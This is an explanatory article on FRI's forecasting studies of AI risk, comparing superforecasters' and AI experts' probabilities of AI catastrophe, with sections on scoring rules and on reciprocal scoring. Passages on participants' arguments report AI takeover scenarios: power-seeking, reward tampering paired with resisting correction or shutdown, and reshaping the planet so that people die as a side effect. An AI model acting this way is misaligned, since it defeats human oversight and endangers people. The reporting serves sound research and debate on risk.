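# Forecasting tournaments and surveys comparing superforecasters, economists and AI experts on AI risk

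## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are collected and compared

Participants in forecasting tournaments and expert surveys on AI risk estimate the probability that AI will cause a disaster for humanity by a stated date, often 2100. Tournament participants also write out their reasons, argue with one another and revise their estimates, and the organisers reward accuracy. Surveys usually collect only one answer from each person. Since 2022, several such studies have included groups with different training, and the typical answers have differed between groups by factors of about six to more than a hundred.

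Most of these studies come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants in 2022. It compared superforecasters, who are generalists with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, with domain experts, who were recruited for their knowledge of the subject as judged by publications or work history. A year later FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. It had 22 participants, in a skeptic group made up mostly of superforecasters and a concerned group of domain experts. Neither study treated economists as a separate group.

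The case for expecting a catastrophe starts from the possibility that an AI system will end up with goals its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system might seek power over people whatever its goals. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that concerned participants also cited a precedent: as humans spread to most continents, less intelligent large mammals often died out. The study's skeptics expected the world to keep changing slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the XPT's debates on AI with FRI, records more practical doubts: killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, millions of people live in very remote places, and humans would regulate AI and defend themselves.

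### Superforecasters and their record

The word "superforecaster" comes from a competition that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five academic teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions like those intelligence analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock founded with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

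*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project found its best forecasters. About 2,200 volunteers began the first year, spread over twelve experimental conditions that varied their training and whether they worked alone or together. At the end of the year, the researchers took the five most accurate forecasters from each condition, 60 people or roughly the top 2%, and put them into five elite teams of twelve. In the second year, these forecasters beat every other group by a wide margin and did not slip back towards the average, as would be expected if their first-year ranking had been luck.

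It is harder to say how much of that second-year performance came from individual talent, because the 60 also gained strong teammates and a flattering label. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists as an open question how well ordinary forecasters would have done with a similar label.

Superforecasters' track record covers short horizons because the organisers had to score the answers while the tournament was running. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Even within that span, forecasts made further from the outcome were less accurate. On the error measure Mellers and colleagues used, where zero is perfect, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists political knowledge and frequent updating among the predictors of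 accuracy, along with reasoning ability and open-mindedness. The first two suit questions that close soon, but a forecaster cannot check a prediction about 2100 against the outcome a few months later.

Rosenberg and colleagues say that most evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that look ahead two years or less. They cite one study of 25-year forecasts in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some types of question but did much worse than they had over two years or less. No comparable test exists for forecasts that span almost 80 years or for unprecedented events.

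Domain experts are no better qualified in this respect. Tetlock's earlier study, published in 2005, gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics and found that they were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues caution against reading too much into that result, since the specialists answered anonymously and were not competing. Still, a reader choosing between an AI expert and a superforecaster on extinction by 2100 has to weigh knowledge of the subject against a record earned on other subjects.

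### Three definitions of disaster

In these studies, "the risk from AI" has meant at least three different things. Participants in the XPT estimated the probability of **catastrophe**, defined as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and of **extinction**, defined as the human population falling below 5,000. Participants in the 2023 collaboration estimated the probability of **existential catastrophe**, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population under one million. In each case, AI had to be the cause.

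The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 that Hadshar and Rosenberg and colleagues report. It also includes a fourth question from the collaboration, about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

| Study and event | Less worried group | More worried group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, catastrophe (over 10% die) | Superforecasters: 2.13% | AI experts: 12% | 5.6 |
| XPT, extinction (under 5,000 left) | Superforecasters: 0.38% | AI experts: 3% | 7.9 |
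| Collaboration, over 60% die | Skeptics: 1% | Concerned: 32% | 32 |
| Collaboration, existential catastrophe (final forecasts) | Skeptics: 0.12% | Concerned: 20% | 167 |

Estimates of AI risk depend on how the outcome is defined. The superforecasters' probability of extinction is less than a fifth of their probability of catastrophe, and the experts' is a quarter of theirs. The definition also affects the size of the disagreement. The 22 people in the collaboration differed by a factor of 32 about mass death and by a factor of well over a hundred about existential catastrophe, partly because the skeptics thought it far more plausible that AI would kill most people than that it would kill everyone.

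A fixed discount cannot convert one measure into another, because the definitions only partly overlap. If the population dropped to 4,000 and then recovered, that would be extinction under the XPT's definition but not an existential catastrophe under the collaboration's. A population stuck at half a million for a million years would be an existential catastrophe under the collaboration's definition but not extinction under the XPT's. A slow decline to zero over sixty years could be an extinction but not a catastrophe in the XPT's sense, since it might never kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

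Figures from outside these studies are also hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. Hadshar warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, though people often set the two side by side. Ord was estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if people survived, and the estimate ran to 2120. The jump from 7.9 to 167 in the table does not show that opinion in general grew more divided between 2022 and 2023, because the XPT and the collaboration had different participants, and FRI chose the collaboration's 22 because they disagreed.

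### Why the figures are medians

The median is the middle answer when a group's answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Researchers prefer it to the mean, or ordinary average, for this kind of question, and the skeptics' first answers in the collaboration show why. Eleven people gave probabilities of existential catastrophe ranging from 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, to 3%. Their median was 0.1% and their mean was 0.54%. Half of that mean came from a single answer of 3%. If that answer had been 6%, the mean would have risen to about 0.8% and the median would not have changed. When most answers are close to zero, the mean mostly reflects the views of the one or two most worried members. Averaging on a logarithmic scale has the opposite problem, because a single answer of one in a billion pulls the result down.

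The concerned group's answers were further from zero, ranging from 4% to 65%, and the choice between median and mean hardly matters for them. The median was 25% and the mean was 28.4%.

The choice between median and mean greatly affects the comparison of the two groups. The concerned group's median was initially 250 times the skeptics' median, and its mean was 53 times theirs. By the end, the ratio of medians had fallen to 167 and the ratio of means to 52. The medians also don't show how close some members of the two groups were, with the most worried skeptic starting at 3% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 4%. The median is the right measure of what a typical member of each group believes. Someone estimating the expected harm from AI might reasonably want the mean as well, because the high answers account for most of that harm.

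### Scoring a forecast of something that may never happen

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. If *p* is the probability a person gave, and *o* is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives 90% to an event that does not happen scores 0.81. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for "it happens" and "it does not happen", which doubles these numbers and gives a scale from 0 to 2. On either scale a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting an honest belief.

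Brier scores distinguish good forecasters from poor ones over hundreds of questions with mixed outcomes, but they would barely distinguish the XPT's two median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. If humanity survives, the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.0038², or about 0.000014, and the experts' 3% will score 0.03², or 0.0009. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters would lead by less than 0.001. On the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2, their lead would be about 0.0018, whereas superforecasters beat untrained people working alone by 0.21 in the first week of a question. The lower forecast would most likely score better even if the true chance of extinction were 3%, because there would still be a 97% chance that it didn't happen.

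Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for a low forecast of extinction over a higher one. A 0.38% chance of extinction by then implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and a 3% chance implies 97%. Survival would therefore favour the lower forecast by a factor of 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.027. Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally would then trust the lower one 50.7% to 49.3%. Favouring it by ten to one would take about 86 independent cases without an extinction (ln 10 / ln 1.027), but only one case can be observed.

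The same sum for the other pairs of medians comes out somewhat better, though still out of reach.

| Forecasts compared | Brier scores if the event does not happen | Factor favouring the lower forecast | Cases needed for ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: 0.38% and 3% | 0.000014 and 0.0009 | 1.027 | about 86 |
| XPT catastrophe: 2.13% and 12% | 0.00045 and 0.0144 | 1.11 | about 22 |
| Existential catastrophe: 0.12% and 20% | 0.0000014 and 0.04 | 1.25 | about 10 |

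Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 3% forecast by nearly eight to one, but few or no people would be left to score the forecasts.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic rule for such questions, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. This rule is more sensitive near zero, so it makes forecasters think harder about the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens. However, the rule cannot supply the missing cases, and the count of 86 is the same under either rule. FRI's organisers therefore looked for substitutes. For the XPT's questions beyond 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

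Some critics conclude that a single probability is the wrong format for AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in this case. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is one in six if only the known star counts, and four in six if all three uncertain faces also have stars. The paper calls these two numbers belief and plausibility. Reporting both shows how much is unknown, which a single figure such as 3% does not.

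In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, partly agrees, saying that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the XPT's numbers may be too high or too low. The defence is that officials already act on unstated guesses about these risks, and written numbers at least let people see where they disagree. This modest claim is consistent with the arithmetic above. The wording of a question can also change the answers, so the numbers are more useful for comparing groups who answered the same question than for measuring the risk itself.

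### The studies in order

FRI's own series has run alongside separate surveys of AI researchers and a survey that asked economists about AI's economic effects. Its main dates are these:

- June to October 2022: the XPT. FRI released its report in July 2023, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published the journal version. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reviewed the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known.
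- April and May 2023: the adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned specialists. Rosenberg and colleagues posted the results on 11 March 2024.
- November 2025: the public launch of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI specialists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public.

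## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2021, Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run a large tournament on threats to humanity. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* had come out the year before, and many people cited its table of risks for lack of anything better. Karger recalls in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what specialists thought. They designed the tournament to provide one and to see whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade one another.

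### Participants, stages and prizes

Anyone could apply through *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an online form from Phil Tetlock's research team, and the organisers also recruited through their professional networks. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers then chose experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject, which gave them about 30 specialists in AI but only about ten in nuclear risk. Karger calls this a convenience sample. Its members had to be willing to give four months to the exercise, and many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously.

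FRI's publications give the same total, 169 participants, but different numbers of superforecasters and experts. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the table of AI forecasts in the same post includes answers from 88 superforecasters. Someone most likely swapped the two numbers, which would mean 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part.

Everyone had to estimate the probability of catastrophe and of extinction from several sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, and could answer more. The work went through four stages:

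1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from various fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with one another and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams, and its members made their last changes.

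At every stage, participants explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words. They argued in comments on an online platform. One participant remembers a team of about a dozen people, most of them using anonymous usernames.

The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion. For questions that would close by 2030, they set money aside to reward the most accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. To reward persuasion, they gave cash to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

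Karger and colleagues had proposed a stricter test of persuasion in their plan of March 2022. Under that test, an explanation would earn credit only for making its readers more accurate. The credit from each reader is the drop in that reader's Brier score, where *p* is the probability before reading, Δ the change afterwards and *o* the outcome:

(*p* − *o*)² − (*p* + Δ − *o*)²

Suppose an explanation lowers a reader's forecast from 40% to 20%. The writer gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event does not happen and loses 0.28 if it does, because the explanation made the forecast less accurate. This test requires a known outcome, so it could not work for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Teammates' votes can be counted immediately, but they measure only which explanations people liked.

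### How reciprocal scoring works

The organisers also needed a way to reward careful work on questions about 2050 and 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had proposed doing this by dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the bigger the prize would be.

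For each long-run question in the XPT, participants gave their own probability and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the two predictions counted for the prize. On a hypothetical question about the probability of some disaster by 2100, the median might be 1% among superforecasters and 4% among experts.

| Participant | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Sum of squared errors, in percentage points |
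|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 2% | 5% | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Erik | 1% | 1% | 7% | 0 + 9 = 9 |

Dana wins, although Dana's own forecast is far from both medians and Erik's matches one of them exactly. The organisers can work out the winner as soon as everyone has answered.

The method is meant to give forecasters an incentive to study the question. A forecaster who expects the others to be careful does best by working out what a careful person would conclude, which requires studying the question. But everyone might instead settle on the same lazy guess. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win money only if all three agree. They could agree on zero without thinking, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change.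 But if the forecasters know that one of them always does the serious modelling, the lazy answers no longer win money, provided that everyone who does the modelling expects to reach the same answer.

An experiment reported in the same paper gives the method some support. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win money for being close to the actual outcome, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. Those predicting the panel did about as well as those predicting the outcome, with median scores of −0.52 and −0.53 on a standardised measure of error, where lower is better. The lottery group's median was −0.34. On a second measure, which covered the whole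 range of values each person thought possible, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the outcome.

That result covers forecasts less than four weeks ahead. The XPT also failed to meet a condition of the incentive argument, because its two groups did not expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. An AI expert who thought extinction had a 10% chance, but knew that most superforecasters would say less than 1%, would have earned the most by predicting less than 1% for them. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewarded people for knowing what others believed, whether or not they thought those beliefs were correct.

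The method also discourages people from using evidence that others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help when evidence is hard to find, but they do little for an expert whose evidence everyone has seen and most superforecasters find unconvincing.

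Karger says that FRI's report therefore relies mainly on people's own probabilities, for which they were not directly paid. Hadshar lists incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary surveys. The prizes may well have made people work harder in general, but no one stood to gain or lose by answering 0.38% instead of 3%.

### AI compared with other threats

Hadshar also gives medians for 2030 and 2050, which the table sets beside those for 2100.

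| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88 people) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts (30 people) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Extinction, superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts (29 people) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

Over longer horizons, the ratio between the two groups' estimates shrank, but the difference in percentage points grew. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, while the experts put it at one in 5,000, which is 200 times higher. For extinction by 2100, the experts' estimate was about 8 times higher, but the difference had grown from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Timing explains some of this, because the typical superforecaster placed nearly all of the risk in the second half of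 the century. The superforecasters' figure for 2050 is only 8% of their figure for 2100, compared with 37% for the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and most alike on nuclear war. The medians for extinction by 2100 show how much this comparison depends on the unit. The AI and nuclear rows compare superforecasters with specialists in that subject, and the last row compares them with all the experts.

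| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 1 | about 0 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters is much larger for AI extinction than for nuclear extinction in percentage points, but the two gaps are almost the same as ratios. Karger argues that the right measure depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone multiplying the probability of a disaster by its harm will get an answer about eight times larger for AI with the experts' figure than with the superforecasters', and the ratio is almost as large for nuclear war. Someone who wants to keep every risk below 1% would worry about AI but not nuclear war on the experts' figures, and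 about neither on the superforecasters'.

Superforecasters and experts agreed almost perfectly on asteroids and similar causes, which rules out the explanation that experts give higher answers to any question about a remote danger. Karger points out that this subject also has the best historical data. Both groups could start from a known frequency there, whereas they had to rely on judgment for the subjects on which they disagreed.

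Superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, almost twice their figure for AI, and biological catastrophe 1.8%. They considered AI the most likely of the three to cause extinction, at 0.38%, about five times their nuclear figure and about thirty times their biological figure of 0.012%. FRI got the biological figures by adding separate answers on natural and engineered pathogens from a post-tournament survey. It had kept engineered pathogens out of the main discussion because its funders feared spreading dangerous information.

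The superforecasters' median estimates for individual causes of extinction add up to less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. FRI asked about the total separately, and medians of different questions need not add up, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely on the exact values.

A survey of the public gives a stronger reason. FRI asked several hundred people online about the same risks, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and experts' medians. When FRI then showed these people a list of unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some of the fall probably came from people picking the smallest number on the list, because when FRI later removed the lowest entries, several people chose the lowest one remaining. Karger said in 2024 that FRI had not yet tried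 this with superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement, expected both groups' answers to change less than the public's, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

The tournament's own materials may also have influenced participants. A commenter on Hadshar's post noticed that the background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' first median for extinction was 6%. But the superforecasters had access to the same list and began at 0.5%, so any influence it had was far from uniform.

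### How little the medians moved

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament, but forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 converged more than that phrase suggests. From the private forecasts of the first stage to the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference between the medians shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to 7.9.

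The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which on its own would have widened the gap. If arguments caused these changes, they moved both groups only toward lower estimates.

Karger doubts that the change means much. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts were independent of one another, and participants had spent months in shared discussions. News during those months may have reassured the experts, and experts dropped out more often than superforecasters, which could have shifted their median without anyone changing their mind. Too few people gave early forecasts on the shorter-run questions for the organisers to compare them with the final ones. In the journal version, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views, and suggest that people were looking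 for evidence to confirm what they already thought.

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, as quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, FRI went back to a few of them in May 2023 and found that they mostly stood by their forecasts.

### The people who predicted others best

Superforecasters scored better than experts at predicting what participants would say. In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores also tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. Hadshar reports the medians for the top fifth of each group:

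| By 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Top-fifth superforecasters (16) | All AI experts (about 30) | Top-fifth AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Much of the disagreement disappears among these people. The experts' median for extinction is less than three times the superforecasters', while in the full groups it is eight times as high. If people who are better at predicting other people are also better at predicting the world, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar cites evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts but none for long-range ones.

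Hadshar also raises the main objection, that familiarity could explain the superforecasters' advantage without any greater insight into AI. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The familiarity explanation also fits the finding in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

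Familiarity explains less well why the more successful predictors *within* each group gave lower estimates. Another possible explanation is that people assume others think as they do. An expert who put extinction from AI at 20%, and expected everyone else to say the same, would have missed the superforecasters' median by almost 20 points and the experts' by 17. Someone at 0.1% who made the same assumption would have missed the two medians by less than 0.3 points and 2.9 points respectively. If errors are measured in percentage points, this habit would hurt worried people's scores far more than unworried people's, even if the worried people were right about AI. The journal version provides some evidence that this happened, since strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

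This mechanism would push people with very high estimates out of the top fifth. It would not by itself explain why the remaining experts ended up at 0.24%, below the overall median of either group. But that figure comes from only five people, so one or two different experts could have changed it a lot.

### What the teams argued about

Each team wrote a summary of its discussion, and Hadshar sorted the arguments by subject. Karger cautions that researchers and their assistants chose what to highlight from a very large body of text.

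The teams argued first about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. Doubters thought larger models and more computing power would not be enough without a new breakthrough, and pointed to earlier failed predictions of human-level AI. Others answered that progress had been faster than forecast, and that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to.

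AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its consequences. The AI experts' median forecast for when an AI system would meet a long list of demanding capabilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI writing at least three New York Times bestsellers, the years were 2038 and 2050. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The two groups were apparently imagining different things by advanced AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. Even when told to assume human-level AI by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

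The argument about whether AI *could* kill nearly everyone depended on the XPT's definition of extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, enough on their own to prevent extinction by this definition. Another team reasoned that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

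Worried participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains and technologies no one has yet thought of. Several of these would kill far more people in cities than in remote places, so they support a forecast of catastrophe better than one of extinction. Participants answered the point about remote villagers more directly by suggesting that an AI might change the whole planet for its own purposes. It might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, or cool the climate to suit its computers. People everywhere would then die as a side effect, without anyone having to find them. The objection about logistics is strong against a campaign of killing but weak against this scenario, though the AI would need enormous physical power to change the planet in this way.

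The less worried side saw no reason for AI systems to bear ill will towards people, and suggested that the systems might look for resources in space. One team's AI expert replied that an AI trained to maximise a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it as intended. People who noticed would want to correct the system or switch it off. The AI could foresee this, and could protect its reward only by preventing them from interfering. This argument doesn't require hostility, but it assumes that the system pursues future reward and can plan well enough to resist.

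The teams also disagreed about how people would respond. Those with low forecasts expected governments to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and, if necessary, use military force to stop it seizing mines and factories. They also expected safety research to keep growing. Those with high forecasts thought armed forces and companies would hand over control because automated decisions are faster and cheaper. One team cited a forecasting competition run by the company Hypermind, in which people underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety.

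Opinions about human institutions may also have shaped the answers on other subjects. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger suggests that some people see the world as more fragile than others do. But someone could also give high estimates for all three because they expect AI to make biological or nuclear disasters more likely.

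### Where extra money should go

Before and after the tournament, FRI asked all participants how they would divide resources among the threats. In one question they divided an additional $10,000, and in another the time of 100 new researchers. In a third they divided $50 billion, imagining that no one was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, with one exception. When superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament, they gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar's explanation is that they considered AI underfunded at the time, so an extra $10,000 would do more good there even if nuclear risk deserved the larger budget overall.

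Another possible explanation is that the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause mass death but less likely to cause extinction, and the question about $10,000 was specifically about existential risk. They could therefore put AI first without thinking it was as dangerous as the experts did. The two groups mostly agreed on where additional money should go, although their median forecasts for extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

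## The 2023 collaboration between AI-risk skeptics and concerned specialists

Some readers of the XPT's results suspected that its participants had failed to agree about AI because they barely knew the subject. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many of them had never encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that even the "AI experts" might have been people who make robot arms. He doubted that even a smart person could learn the subject in a couple of months while also debating a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He was also unprepared to argue about whether recent AI advances were hype, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people still thought so.

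Rosenberg and colleagues say they designed the 2023 collaboration partly to test such criticisms. Alexander and McCluskey published their criticisms in July 2023, after the collaboration had finished, but others had complained earlier. In March 2023 Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem of the tournament that team members had commented less as it went on. If too little engagement was the problem, better advocates and more time should have brought the two sides closer.

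### Who took part and what they did

FRI chose the 11 skeptics from XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records, so the study did not simply compare forecasters with AI specialists.

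Open Philanthropy also paid for the study, recommended some of the skeptics' reading and supplied one of the outside experts who answered their questions. People who take AI risk seriously helped choose who would argue for it, which largely answers the complaint about weak advocates. But the concerned group reflects one network's opinion of who argues the case well, so its forecasts cannot represent those of AI researchers in general.

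The collaboration ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material on existential risk from AI. Both groups then argued on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. FRI moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, or roughly three per person. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's research agency ARIA.

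FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant 31, partly because the skeptics had extra reading and sessions and partly because they chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The study therefore did more to acquaint skeptics with the case for concern than to acquaint concerned participants with the case against it. This makes it a better test of Alexander's complaint about people who had not heard the worrying arguments than of some other readers' suspicion that AI specialists spend too little time with thoughtful doubters.

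### Small changes, mostly for outside reasons

Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at the start and again at the end.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

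Five of the skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth increase only corrected a typing error. The group's median rose, but its mean fell. The skeptic who started at 3% ended at 2% or less, which alone is enough to explain the fall in the mean.

In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. If each of the six had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of all six moving down would have been 1 in 64, so the shift was probably more than noise. However, they had all lived through the same two months, when GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to react to it.

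Three of the six gave those reactions, or the prospect of regulation, as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about what regulation might achieve, which the discussions may have encouraged. The three cuts total 38 percentage points, about three quarters of the whole group's fall.

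Argument probably influenced two of the others more. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. The other had come to think that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a later account of the research, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its abstract, on Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton School page, covers two studies and states that neither group changed its long-term estimates. The 2024 report had called the 2023 result "mild convergence". That description fits the 2023 numbers better, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the debate caused most of the change.

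Scholars who enter adversarial collaborations also seldom adopt their opponents' views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had new data to respond to because they had designed studies to test their competing predictions, while the participants in FRI's collaboration had one another's arguments and the news.

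### Stating the other side's case

At the end of the project, FRI asked each participant for the three best arguments on each side. It then compared the arguments each group gave for its own position with those the other group gave for that position. The table lists the main arguments each group gave for its own position.

| Argument | Did the other side list it? |
|---|---|
| *Skeptics:* many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Yes |
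| *Skeptics:* killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| *Skeptics:* theory deserves little weight without real examples | Yes |
| *Skeptics:* people will probably learn to align and control AI | Roughly, as a point about stopping dangerous technologies |
| *Skeptics:* little evidence suggests that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | Not as a separate point |
| *Skeptics:* 2100 is too soon | No |
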